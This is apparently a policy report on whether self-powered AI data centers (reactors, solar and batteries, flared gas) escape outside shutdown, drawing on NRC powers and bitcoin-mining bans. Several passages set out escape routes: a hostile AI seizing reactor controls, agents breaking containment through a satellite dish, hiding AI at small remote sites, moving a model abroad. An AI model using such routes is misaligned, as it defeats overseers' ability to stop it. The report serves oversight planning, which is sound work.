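This would weaken the human check in two ways. A refusal by staff would matter less if the owner could certify their replacements, and a remote link would give hackers, or a hostile AI system, a target that an old control room doesn't offer. The turbine controls at Duane Arnold still date from the 1960s. As part of its deal with Google, Constellation, the largest operator of American reactors, will use Google's Gemini AI models to help with plant operations and cybersecurity. Google is one of the companies whose AI might one day need to be stopped. The deal shouldn't give an AI model control of a reactor, because NRC rules already require plants to protect their safety systems from cyberattack, usually by isolating them from outside networks.

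### Why an existing reactor needs the grid

When operators drop the control rods into a reactor, the chain reaction stops within seconds and the plant soon produces no electricity. The fuel stays hot, because the radioactive atoms that fission has left in it continue to decay. A common approximation gives this decay heat as a fraction of the reactor's earlier power:

fraction = 0.066 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

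Here t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. Palisades makes about 2,500 MW of heat to produce its 805 MW of electricity. If it shut down after a year at full power, its decay heat would be roughly as follows.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 6.4% | 160 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 27 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 12 MW |
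| 1 week | 0.25% | 6 MW |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 3.5 MW |

The 12 MW of heat that remains after a day could boil away more than 400 tonnes of water in the following 24 hours. Pumps must keep removing this heat, and in most existing reactors they need outside electricity over the long run. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but it also cut the plant's grid supply. The tsunami then flooded the backup generators, and three cores melted.

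NRC design rules require a large nuclear plant to have two independent circuits from the grid, as well as emergency diesel generators, which typically have about a week's fuel. If both circuits fail, the license usually gives operators 24 hours to restore one. If they can't, they then have six hours to shut the reactor down.

In practice, a grid failure usually stops the reactor much sooner. When a turbine suddenly has nowhere to send its power, it speeds up, and the plant's protective systems shut the reactor down. During the blackout of August 2003, nine American reactors shut down automatically. Four in Ontario reduced power and stayed ready to reconnect, which American plants generally can't do.

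So a campus wired directly to an existing American reactor could not rely on it to outlast a regional blackout. The campus would lose its nuclear supply within seconds of the grid failing, or within about a day at best, and would then depend on gas or diesel like any other data center. The frequency swings caused by synchronized AI training would also be a serious problem for a reactor and turbine with no grid to steady them.

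Newer reactor designs depend less on grid power for safety. Westinghouse's AP1000, the large reactor that Fermi America wants to build, can cool itself for 72 hours without pumps or outside power. NuScale persuaded the NRC that its reactor doesn't need grid power for safety. Such a plant could supply an off-grid campus if its owner added equipment to start it and steady its frequency.

### Ordering a reactor to stop

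The NRC may make an order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the owner broke the rules deliberately. The owner can demand a hearing but must obey in the meantime unless it persuades the agency to lift the order. An operator could comply within seconds by using a switch in the control room to shut the reactor down, although a gradual shutdown over several hours is easier on the equipment.

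The agency used this power in March 1979, when it ordered five reactors to shut down within 48 hours because of an error in the computer program engineers had used to check whether the reactors' pipes could withstand earthquakes. In March 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. No other power source used at data centers has a dedicated national regulator with comparable authority over a running plant.

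The NRC's authority to order a shutdown depends on the reason for the order. The Atomic Energy Act, which gives the NRC its authority, directs it to protect people from nuclear hazards and to safeguard "the common defense and security". An AI system that had taken over a plant's controls would plainly justify a shutdown order. It is much less clear that the NRC could shut down a properly functioning reactor because its customer's AI was dangerous, and a court might well rule that it could not. The Act also gives the NRC a broader power to suspend licenses, or even take over a plant, when it judges this necessary for defense and security. But Congress must first have declared a war or a national emergency, which could take too long in an AI emergency.

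Officials would also have to choose how to cut off the data center's power. Cutting the transmission lines to a reactor would probably shut it down, but would also remove the supply that its cooling pumps are meant to use. An evacuation or a strike by all the staff would probably shut it down too, but would leave no one to watch over the fuel, which needs attention for weeks afterwards. A safer method is to open the circuit breakers between the reactor and the data center and leave the plant's own supply intact. If the plant has a strong grid connection, it could then sell its power elsewhere.

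An owner determined to defy a shutdown order would be much harder to stop with a reactor than with a gas plant. Cutting off the fuel supply would take a year or so to shut the reactor down, or several years with some new designs, and using force would risk damaging a hot core. The NRC's legal power is the strongest that any agency has over an on-site plant, but it depends on licensed people agreeing to comply.

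### Reactors that other departments approve

The Energy Department and the military can approve some of their own reactors without the NRC, and the Trump administration has been expanding these alternatives. In May 2025, the president ordered the Energy Department to use its authority to approve privately funded reactors for AI infrastructure on land that the department controls. The order also told it to designate AI data centers at those sites as critical defense facilities where appropriate. Under its Janus program to put small reactors on bases, the Army identified a preferred location at Fort Benning, Georgia, for three Radiant reactors in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

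To sell such a design commercially, a company still needs the NRC's approval, but the process is getting shorter. A rule the agency finalized in October lets applicants reuse safety analyses and test data from the two departments. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, said this could let reactors bypass independent civilian review, in part because some of the data may be classified. The NRC replied that it would still evaluate each application itself and that its safety standards had not changed, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. But the agency has been losing staff faster than usual, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

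The Energy Department's route is probably more worrying than the faster NRC reviews for someone who wants outsiders to be able to stop dangerous AI. The department would presumably have even broader power than the NRC to stop a reactor on its own land, and might find it easier to act for reasons unrelated to nuclear safety. But it is also promoting AI, lending as much as $4.4 billion to restart reactors, and perhaps relying on the same data centers for its own work. A campus on its land could have a reactor with ten years of fuel, a small crew without individual NRC licenses, and defense-facility status. Shutting it down would depend on a department that had wanted it built. No such campus was running in late 2026.

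## Solar and battery campuses that need no fuel

A campus that ran entirely on solar panels and batteries would have no fuel supplier for officials to pressure. It is the case that most challenges the argument that private power only shifts a data center's dependence from the utility to other outsiders. Such campuses are still mostly hypothetical. The four on-site plants that Cleanview found running at American AI data centers in June 2026 all burned gas, and the best-known solar site started with only 2,000 chips.

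### Sizing for the worst days

A data center with a constant load of 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh a day. Solar panels have to generate all of that in daylight, so their capacity must be several times the load, and batteries must cover the night. *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable* (Vernon, 2024) assumes a battery that can carry the load for 18 hours. It calculates how many panels the site would need to supply the full 2,400 MWh on the least sunny day in a year of weather data, and how many it would need if generators supplied about 1 percent of the year's electricity.

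| Site of a 100 MW data center | Panels needed without generators | Panels needed with generators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tucson, Arizona | 1,477 MW | 583 MW |
| Yuma, Arizona | 1,773 MW | 526 MW |
| El Paso, Texas | 3,017 MW | 606 MW |
| San Antonio, Texas | 4,216 MW | 851 MW |

In El Paso, covering the last 1 percent takes five times as many panels. On most days the extra panels go unused because the battery is already full. A campus with a bigger battery that saved energy from one day to the next would need fewer panels. Vernon calls his estimates rough.

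Newkirk and colleagues found a similar pattern across the United States. The cost of a solar site depends much more on its worst five days than on its yearly sunlight. Electricity from a solar microgrid would cost 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at a dry site in western Colorado and 61 cents at a foggy one in northern California, although both get about the same yearly sunlight. S&P Global (2026) points out that snow can also stay on the panels for several days.

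### The Offgrid AI design

In 2024, researchers from the companies Paces, Scale Microgrids and Stripe proposed a design called Offgrid AI, which uses gas to cover the worst days for solar power. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) describes a version with a constant load of 500 MW, enough for about 360,000 H100 chips. Over a year, solar power supplies 90 percent of its electricity and gas supplies the other 10 percent.

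The panels cover 19.7 square miles, slightly less than Manhattan. The batteries take up 0.12 square miles and the gas plant 0.04. Newkirk and colleagues assume 4.17 acres per megawatt, so the land would hold about 3,000 MW of panels, six times the load. Reinhardt's count of roughly 5 million panels implies 600 watts per panel, which is normal for a solar farm.

Many locations go about 18 hours a day without useful sun, according to Reinhardt. Supplying 500 MW for that long would take 9,000 MWh of batteries. Newkirk and colleagues' model gives a similar result. One of their designs in southern California has 447 MW of panels and 1,056 MWh of batteries for a peak load of 65 MW. Scaled up to 500 MW, the design would need 3,400 MW of panels and 8,100 MWh of batteries. The batteries would fill about 1,600 containers.

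The design includes gas to save money. *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, in North American Clean Energy, gives the designers' estimate that a system with 44 percent solar power costs about the same as gas alone, and that one with 90 percent costs $23 more per megawatt-hour. Reaching 100 percent would mean paying for panels and batteries that sit idle for most of the year.

An operator could also do without the last few hours of power. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that raising a site's availability from 90 to 99 percent saves computing worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that each further "nine" is worth roughly a tenth as much as the one before. By that measure, 99 percent availability was worth paying for in every climate zone they tested except Seattle's, but 99.9 percent was not worth paying for in any of them.

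### If someone cut off the gas

If the 500 MW site permanently lost its gas supply, it would lose up to a tenth of its electricity over a year, or 438 gigawatt-hours, equal to about 36 days at full load. The shortages would come mostly in winter and after cloudy days, when the battery starts the night partly charged and runs out before dawn. In a sunny season, the operator might not need gas for weeks.

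The operator could also predict a shortage, because it knows at sunset how much energy the battery holds. It could then switch off some of the chips early and keep the rest running until morning. I roughly estimate from Vernon's figures that on the least sunny day of his weather year, 3,000 MW of panels could carry a constant load of about 200 MW in Tucson, 170 MW in Yuma, 100 MW in El Paso or 70 MW in San Antonio, slightly less after battery losses. That is enough to run between 50,000 and 145,000 H100s without gas. If snow covered every panel, a full battery could supply a twentieth of the campus's full load for 15 days.

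The loss may be less than a tenth. By Vernon's figures, a site with 3,000 MW of panels would need its generators for only about 1 percent of its electricity in three of the four cities, although his model ignores battery losses. At 1 percent, the generators would burn about 3 million gallons of diesel a year. An owner could store that much in tanks and would not need a pipeline.

The owner might not buy generators. Vernon puts their cost at about $800 per kilowatt, compared with $40,000 per kilowatt for a data center with its servers. Adding 1 percent more computing capacity would cost about $400 per kilowatt and make up for slowing down on the 10 to 20 worst days of the year. pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024) reports that the Offgrid AI team also thought training sites might be able to "eliminate generators entirely".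 An official who controlled the gas would therefore have little leverage over a site like this, and the owner could remove that leverage by doing without generators.

### Comparing solar with gas and the grid

Newkirk and colleagues compare four ways to power a data center with 100,000 H100 chips. Two use solar panels and batteries, one distributing alternating current (AC) and the other direct current (DC). The third is an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and the fourth is a grid connection. They divided the continental United States into 4,317 hexagons, calculated the hourly load in each from the chips' measured power use and the local weather, and searched for the cheapest off-grid designs that could meet that load in 99 percent of hours.

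They then added the cost of waiting:

speed-adjusted cost = (construction + operation + computing lost before opening) ÷ electricity delivered

They discount all these amounts at 7 percent a year. Based on the chips' market rent, each year of waiting costs about $2.1 billion.

The grid is usually the cheapest option before counting the cost of waiting. With that cost included, DC solar is cheapest in 85 percent of locations and the grid in nearly all the rest. These include Maine, where connections are fastest, and East Texas and Georgia, where power is cheap and a connection takes three years. If gas plants take three years instead of four, gas is cheapest in 35 percent of locations, the grid in 9 percent, and DC solar in about 55 percent.

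Panels, batteries and chips all use direct current. An AC site converts the panels' output to alternating current and later converts it back, and each conversion loses energy and adds equipment costs. The DC design is 18 percent cheaper on average.

The 85 percent figure is a share of the map, and developers don't choose sites at random. The paper also leaves out piston engines, whose shorter delivery times would remove much of solar's advantage. Gas gets cheaper per kilowatt-hour as a site grows, while solar doesn't. A gigawatt campus would need about 40 square miles of panels, and the researchers assume that developers can get land without delay.

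### What developers are building

The closest thing to a working example is a small site in Sparks, Nevada, that the data center developer Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials opened in June 2025. It combines solar panels with used electric-car batteries that can deliver 12 MW and store 63 MWh. The site held 2,000 GPUs, according to Energy Connects' *Crusoe, Redwood Partner on Data Center Powered by Used Batteries* (2025). Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* reports that Crusoe's chief executive said the site took about four months to get running.

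At the launch, Crusoe (2025) described the data centers as off-grid. Nine months later, Crusoe (2026) reported that the solar and battery system had been available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, which means it was unavailable for about 40 hours. The company's cloud service reached 99.9 percent availability by using the grid as backup.

Crusoe is expanding the site from four modular data centers to 24 on what Redwood calls "the same energy infrastructure". pv magazine puts the new demand at 20 MW, well above the 12 MW the batteries can deliver. The original four modules probably used about 3 MW, so a full battery could run them for some 21 hours. At its maximum output of 12 MW, it would last about five hours and still leave part of the enlarged site without power. Unless the companies add more equipment, the expansion will make the site much more dependent on the grid.

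Google's renewable projects also use the grid. Fierce Network mentions a new data center in Minnesota supplied with 200 MW of solar power through the grid. In late 2024, Google partnered with the developer Intersect Power to build data centers beside new solar, wind and battery plants, which are meant to add capacity to the grid as well as serve Google. A year later, Google's parent company agreed to buy Intersect. The one Google plant that SemiAnalysis describes as off-grid, in Armstrong County, Texas, burns gas.

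Cheaper long-term storage could make solar campuses more practical. Crusoe has agreed to buy 12,000 MWh of iron-air batteries from Form Energy, enough to run a 500 MW campus for a day. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) considers hydrogen for the same purpose.

### Inverters, breakers and wear

An AC solar campus depends on inverters, which supply so little current in a short circuit that the site may need extra machines for its breakers to work. A DC campus avoids most inverters, but its fault currents are harder to interrupt because direct current never drops to zero. Alternating current does so 120 times a second, which helps a breaker put out the arc that forms as it opens. The DC breakers now available can interrupt only about 2,500 amps, so Newkirk and colleagues divide each 30 MW data hall into blocks of about 2 MW. They acknowledge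 that some of the protective equipment isn't on the market yet and that most electricians specialize in AC. The first DC campuses would probably rely on a small number of specialists.

Solar panels and batteries wear out slowly. Newkirk and colleagues expect panels to last 25 years and lose about 14 percent of their output in that time. They expect the batteries to be replaced after 13 years, although these would still have about 89 percent of their capacity. The solar company Erthos told Fierce Network that its systems last 40 years and their batteries around 20, but no large battery plant of this kind has run that long.

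Inverters usually fail sooner, after 10 to 15 years. A 3,000 MW solar field with 4 MW inverters has 750 of them. If they last 15 years and their ages are evenly spread, 50 fail each year, taking out about 7 percent of the field. The site could absorb the first few years of failures because it wastes much of its midday power. In Newkirk and colleagues' model of a summer week in Albuquerque, the panels' peak output is eight times the load. A new solar campus that received no more spare parts could probably run most of its chips for several years, if the chips lasted. The engine plant modeled earlier would use up its spare capacity within months.

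### What outsiders could still do

A solar campus is nearly a counterexample to the claim that on-site power only shifts its owner's dependence to others. The owner needs no fuel deliveries and few parts, and might not need the approvals that delayed Project Jupiter. Without generators, the site has no pipeline to route across state land and no exhaust that requires an air permit. About 95 percent of the suitable parcels that Offgrid AI identified in the Southwest are private land, though local governments could still refuse permission to build.

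Outsiders have more leverage before the site opens. A battery expert whom Newkirk and colleagues consulted said a large order of battery materials takes about 12 months to arrive, and setting up a new supply chain, for instance after an export ban, would take 18 to 36 months. An export ban could therefore delay a new campus by years but would hardly affect one already running.

A solar campus is also impossible to hide from satellites. Its panels show roughly how much electricity it can generate, more clearly than a gas plant's buildings do. Inspectors could use satellite images to estimate the most computing the site could do, without a meter, if they knew it had no other power source.

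To stop the computers, someone would have to disconnect them from the panels and batteries. In Newkirk and colleagues' main designs, power reaches the data halls through a shared network, so a crew could cut it off at a few places. Vernon suggests splitting a 100 MW data center into ten blocks, each with its own panels, batteries and cable, so that no single failure can take down the whole site. To shut down that site, a crew would have to find and open ten separate connections.

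## What bitcoin miners on flared gas showed about off-grid computing

Bitcoin miners ran computers on private power at remote sites years before AI companies tried it. Some put their machines at oil wells and powered them with gas that would otherwise have been wasted. Governments have tried to stop mining by banning it and by cutting off its electricity. Their attempts give some evidence of what happens when a state uses those powers against large-scale computing.

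Bitcoin miners earn money by running machines that guess answers to a puzzle. The machines make enormous numbers of guesses, and whoever finds a valid answer adds the next block of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger and receives new bitcoins. The number of guesses per second is called the hashrate and is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses. Each guess is independent of the others, so a machine can work almost anywhere that has cheap power and a modest internet connection.

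### Gas that nobody could sell

Oil wells often bring up natural gas along with the oil. If a pipeline would cost more than the gas is worth, the gas is "stranded", and the oil company usually burns it at the top of a stack, which is called flaring. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) estimates that companies flared 139 billion cubic meters worldwide in 2022. That much gas could fuel about 65 GW of data center engines, but it is scattered across many oil fields.

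Miners bring their computers to the gas well. Equipment there first removes water, other liquids and corrosive hydrogen sulfide from the gas. An engine or small turbine then burns the cleaned gas to power racks of mining machines in a shipping container. Such containers stood on remote well pads across North Dakota and Montana by 2021, according to Argus' *Bitcoin miners help US oil producers cut flaring* (2021).

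Generators range from 100 kW to more than 10 MW, according to *Harnessing Wasted Energy*, a guide by the vendor D-Central. Sites tend to be small because a single well supplies limited gas, and the mining research site Hashrate Index considers it largely impractical to pipe gas from five or ten wells to one mine. The gas can also damage machinery. At a North Dakota site where nine wells shared a flare stack, several engines failed before the equipment supplier Enerflex installed a 1,200 kW unit that worked, according to the company's *Flare mitigation through power generation and bitcoin mining*.

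Stranded gas attracts miners because it is cheap. Fortuda puts its cost at 10 to 30 cents per thousand cubic feet, compared with a market price above $3. A thousand cubic feet produces about 115 kilowatt-hours in an engine, so the fuel costs at most 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 2.6 cents. That saving matters to a miner, because a machine of average efficiency for late 2024 earned only about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in mid-2026, at the prices reported in the mining company Luxor's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). AI chips rent for about $1.83 per kilowatt-hour, so even free gas would save an AI company little more than 1 percent of its revenue.

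Evidence on reliability is thin. FlexEnergy Solutions, which sells small turbines for well sites, advertises uptime above 99 percent, but that figure presumably applies to the turbine, not to the well's gas flow, which varies.

The Cambridge survey, the best source on the industry's size, estimates that miners drew 507 MW from otherwise flared gas in June 2024, about 3 percent of all the power they used. Use may have peaked at another time, and the estimate is uncertain because only three of the 44 companies that answered the question used such gas. The same survey estimates all off-grid mining, including hydropower and other sources, at 1.23 GW. That is close to the 1.4 GW total, two years later, for on-site plants that could power a whole AI data center. Large-scale off-grid computing was therefore practical before AI companies adopted it, at least for computers that could stop at any time.

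### From oil wells to AI campuses

Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, began in 2018 as a bitcoin miner running on flared gas. Its partners included the oil companies Devon Energy, Equinor and Exxon Mobil, according to Newsio's *Crusoe Energy sells bitcoin mining unit to focus on huge opportunity* (2025). SPE's *Company Bets Bitcoin Mining Can Ease Flaring*, written when Crusoe had raised only $30 million by selling shares, reports that the company already planned to use its oil-field computers for an AI cloud service.

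Crusoe shifted from mining to AI over several years. Sacra's *Crusoe pivots to AI infrastructure* estimates that mining brought in about 80 percent of Crusoe's revenue in 2023 and 55 percent in 2024, while its AI cloud grew from 14 to 45 percent. In March 2025, Crusoe agreed to sell the mining business to NYDIG, a bitcoin and financial services company. By then the business had deployed more than 425 modular data centers in seven American states and Argentina, totaling over 250 MW, or about 0.6 MW each, according to Crusoe (2025). It had used nearly 22 billion cubic feet of gas in seven years, which a 1 GW plant would burn in three and a half months.

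Crusoe credits its oil-field business with proving that data centers could work in remote places beside their energy source. The company had learned to run gas generators far from a utility, deal with oil producers and build data centers in transportable modules. Its AI business has used all of these skills, except perhaps dealing with oil producers. The Nevada solar site uses modular data centers, and in June 2026 Crusoe announced an agreement with the manufacturer Bergen Engines for about 750 MW of generating capacity.

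But much of the hands-on experience probably went to NYDIG. About 135 of Crusoe's 550 employees worked in mining and were to move with the business, according to Architect Partners' *Crusoe Energy Selling Its Bitcoin Mining Unit to NYDIG* (2025). Running a 0.6 MW container also teaches operators little about keeping the frequency steady at a large AI campus.

### China's ban

China had about half of the world's hashrate before its government banned mining in June 2021, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. The global hashrate dropped to 57 EH/s on June 27. By December 21 it was back to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, as the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports. It recovered largely because miners shipped their machines abroad. Hashrate in the United States rose by two thirds between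 August and January.

What happened inside China is less clear. China's measured share of bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22 percent in September. The Cambridge researchers doubt that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites within a month. They think it more likely that many miners never stopped and at first disguised their locations. Underground miners used off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites to avoid the authorities.

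The Cambridge figures come from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the rewards. A pool can see the internet address of each miner that connects to it. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, participating pools report only their totals by country, and together they cover 32 to 38 percent of the global hashrate. Most of that sample came from pools that were once headquartered in China. A miner can appear to be in another country by routing its connection through a server there. The data for January 2022 showed 3 percent of the world's mining in Germany and 2 percent in Ireland, though the researchers knew of no meaningful mining in either country.

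So neither the zero nor the 22 percent is reliable. The global fall and recovery are much better established, because anyone can estimate the total hashrate from how quickly new blocks appear. These estimates are still noisy from day to day, so the low point may look deeper than it was.

The Cambridge map's latest data are from January 2022. Luxor makes newer estimates from pool data, sales of mining machines and the software the machines run. It put China at 14 percent of global hashrate in late 2025, according to Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025), and at 12 percent, or 115 EH/s, in mid-2026. Machines with the average efficiency of late 2024 would need about 2.7 GW to produce 115 EH/s, slightly more than the Shackelford County plant's total permitted capacity.

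If that is even roughly right, a lot of banned computing was still running in China five years later. Industry sources told Miner Weekly that much of it was in Xinjiang, a vast and thinly populated region, and anonymous posts described unconfirmed police raids there. Some officials may tolerate the mines or profit from them, so the mines' survival doesn't prove that the authorities can't find them. According to Philpot, the state itself runs most of the mining in Venezuela, which reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026.

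### Kazakhstan's disconnection

Many of the miners who left China went to Kazakhstan, which had 18 percent of the global hashrate by August 2021. The country's electricity consumption rose by 8 percent that year, compared with the usual 1 to 2 percent, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*.

On January 21, 2022, Kazakhstan's state-run grid operator, KEGOC, notified miners that it would cut off their power from January 24 until the end of the month. According to Allcom's *Kazakhstan Shuts Down Crypto Mining Farms Till February*, KEGOC sent letters to all 69 registered mining companies, mainly citing the difficulty of balancing supply and demand. A spokeswoman confirmed the dates to Bloomberg. Neftegaz.RU's *Kazakhstan power operator cuts crypto miners off the grid* reports that the head of the industry's association said the cuts had begun earlier, on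 January 17.

This is the clearest case of a state using the grid to stop a whole computing industry. The shutdown took days, and the grid operator didn't have to judge what the computers were doing. It didn't prevent a blackout on January 25, when six units at a power station in Uzbekistan shut down and the overload spread to southern Kazakhstan, according to KEGOC's *Regarding the causes of power outages in the southern regions of Kazakhstan* (2022).

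Kazakhstan's hashrate averaged 24.8 EH/s in January, only 9 percent below its October peak. If every miner had stopped for the last eight days of the month, that alone should have cut the monthly average by about a quarter, and a week-long internet shutdown earlier in January had already interrupted mining. Miners may have added machines after October, and unregistered miners may have kept running. The weaknesses of the Cambridge data could also explain why the drop was so small.

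After years of electricity rationing and action against illegal miners, Kazakhstan's bitcoin hashrate was down to about 15 EH/s in mid-2026, and the country had dropped out of the top ten mining countries. By July its government was offering miners cheap power in exchange for a share of their profits, according to CoinGeek's *Poolin bankrupt, Core Scientific pays $42M to end Proto deal*.

Iran's hashrate fell faster, from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s, after American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 damaged its energy infrastructure and the government began emergency power cuts. The miners there depended on the public grid and stopped when its supply was disrupted. The asymmetry argument assumes that a grid-dependent AI would stop in the same way.

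### How far the comparison with AI goes

A mining machine that loses power loses only the bitcoins it would have earned in the meantime. In the Cambridge survey, 57 percent of companies had deliberately cut their consumption at some point in 2023, often because the grid was short of power. Frontier training, by contrast, needs thousands of closely linked chips. Crusoe's 250 MW of oil-field sites could have powered about 190,000 H100 chips, more than Barnett estimates are needed to train a frontier model, but that capacity was split into more than 400 pieces across two continents.

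Even a mining site with enough power is hard to convert for AI. AI servers need better networking and cooling, higher reliability and far more capital than mining machines, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026), which reports preliminary results from Cambridge's next survey. Only about 10 percent of the miners surveyed had allocated any of their power to AI or similar computing, though many more were considering it.

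Some inference falls between mining and training in how well it suits off-grid sites. A 0.6 MW site could run about 450 H100s, enough for many copies of a model that needs only a few chips. Text answers use little bandwidth, and if the gas ran low, an operator could send users' requests to another site. The obstacle is mostly commercial. At Vernon's price of $40,000 per kilowatt, a 0.6 MW data center with its servers would cost $24 million. Few companies would leave such expensive equipment at a remote well to save a few cents per kilowatt-hour, but someone trying to hide an AI system might accept the expense.

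Such a site would be hard to find because it is far too small for satellites to pick out reliably and has no utility meter. The oil company would know about it, but might see nothing unusual in another container of computers. The Chinese evidence is therefore relevant mostly to inference and to AI that has already spread to many places. It has little relevance to a gigawatt campus, which can't be hidden and couldn't train a model in the usual way if it were split into hundreds of parts. That difference will shrink if developers learn to train frontier models over slow connections.

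Moving hardware is also harder for AI companies. A mining container can be running somewhere else within days, according to D-Central's *Capturing Stranded Energy Resources with Bitcoin Mining*. An AI company that lost its power could ship its chips too, but it would need another building with enough electricity, cooling and fast connections, and such buildings are scarce. A government that shut down a company's only large campus might therefore set it back by much more than the six months that bitcoin needed. But a company with a second campus abroad could send its model there over the internet.

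## What a self-powered campus still needs besides electricity

A campus that generates its own electricity still needs data links, cooling, workers, money, software and parts. It would stop within minutes without cooling but could run for years without new chips. An owner who only wants to run the campus today needs fewer supplies than one who wants to keep it going for years, and expanding it takes different supplies.

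### Network links

A data center exchanges data with the outside world through fiber-optic cables, usually along at least two routes. Telecom companies own most of these cables, and the largest cloud companies own some. If someone cut all of them, customers would lose service at once, and AI agents on the campus could no longer send emails, move money or log in to computers elsewhere.

The chips would keep working without an outside link, because they exchange results over a separate network inside the campus. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two internal networks in Meta's clusters. One carries the results that chips share during training, and the other connects servers to storage and to the software that assigns work. A training run could continue if its data were already on site and the company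 hadn't spread the run across several campuses.

Cutting the cables therefore contains an AI system without stopping it. Gruetzemacher accepts containment as a first step, but warns that almost all of the danger would return if officials restored the links before dealing with the AI. On a campus with its own power, the AI could keep running in isolation for as long as fuel arrived.

A single satellite dish could break the containment. At 20 megabits a second, a plausible upload speed for a consumer dish, a one-terabyte model would take four to five days to upload. But a thousand-word answer is about 6 kilobytes, so the dish could send roughly 400 a second, enough for many AI agents to keep acting on the outside world. Microwave links are faster, but they need another tower within a few tens of kilometers. Officials could ask the satellite company to disable the dish, but that company might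 also own the campus. SpaceX, for example, owns both xAI and Starlink, the largest satellite internet service.

### Cooling water and coolant

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. In most new AI data centers, liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips carries that heat away. If the pumps stop, the chips slow down and then switch themselves off to prevent damage, usually within a minute or two. If the pumps keep running but the site can't release the heat outdoors, the liquid warms up. A loop holding 10 cubic meters of water per megawatt would warm by 10°C in about seven minutes.

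A common way to release the heat is to evaporate water in cooling towers. A campus that got rid of 1 GW of heat this way would evaporate about 36,000 cubic meters of water a day, or 14 Olympic pools, and would need more to flush out the salts left behind. The water usually comes from a local utility or from wells, and whoever controls that supply could shut down the campus by cutting it off, once the campus's reserves ran out. But water is much easier to store than gas. A 12-acre pond 5 meters deep would hold about a week's supply.

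A fully closed cooling loop evaporates no water. Fans blow outdoor air past pipes that hold the warm liquid, and refrigeration machines help on hot days. After the first filling, the site needs only small top-ups, so a water utility has little leverage over it. But this kind of cooling uses more electricity, especially on hot afternoons, when turbines produce less, so the owner needs extra generators.

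Some sites with "closed loop" cooling still consume water. They recirculate the liquid that cools the chips but transfer its heat to a second circuit, which evaporates water in a cooling tower. The liquid near the chips is often water mixed with glycol and corrosion inhibitors. Chemical companies supply it, but an owner can easily store enough to refill the loop.

Cooling rarely fails at a well-maintained site. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions to training on a Meta cluster of about 32,000 GPUs, of which the cooling system caused two.

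### People on site

Meta's cluster had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, and hardware caused 78 percent of them. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight per server, would have about 29 interruptions a day, 22 of them from hardware. Reliability seems to have improved since 2024. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 failures in 54 days, according to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*. That is 3.8 per 1,000 servers a day.

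Many failures don't need a technician. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures. In a study of a 256-GPU system, the figure was 73 percent. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that at another ByteDance cluster, software caused 46 percent of the faults staff recorded, hardware 41 percent, and the building or its environment 13 percent. Someone in another city could fix most of the software faults, but not a broken power supply.

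Spare servers help only if somebody repairs the broken ones. Epoch AI calculates that a cluster of a million GPUs, with 20 server failures an hour, could keep running with 480 spares if each broken server were back in service within a day. If all those failures needed repair and nobody came to work, the spares would run out in 24 hours.

Robots may eventually do this work. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) estimates what it would take to run data centers in space without a crew. Its design needs about 70 repairs and 323 to 349 planned replacements per megawatt each year. At 1 GW, that would mean about 190 repairs a day. The planned replacements are mostly upgrades, so a campus could keep running without many of them.

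These figures are based on assumptions about spacecraft, not records of real data centers, but they give a rough idea of how reliable the robots would have to be. If the robots failed at one task in a thousand, a gigawatt site would still need outside help about 400 times a year. Turyshev finds that permanent staff might become worthwhile at several hundred megawatts or more, even in orbit.

If everyone walked out of a campus on Earth, the power plant would probably fail before the computers did. In the model of 500 engines described earlier, missed oil changes and other missed routine maintenance would use up the spare engines in about two and a half weeks. The owner might find replacement workers before the losses became serious.

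### Paying the bills

Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a 1 GW data center costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or about $23 million a day for the whole site. Much of that pays for chips and buildings the company has already bought, so the daily bills are smaller. Gas for 1 GW, for example, costs about $620,000 a day at $3 per thousand cubic feet.

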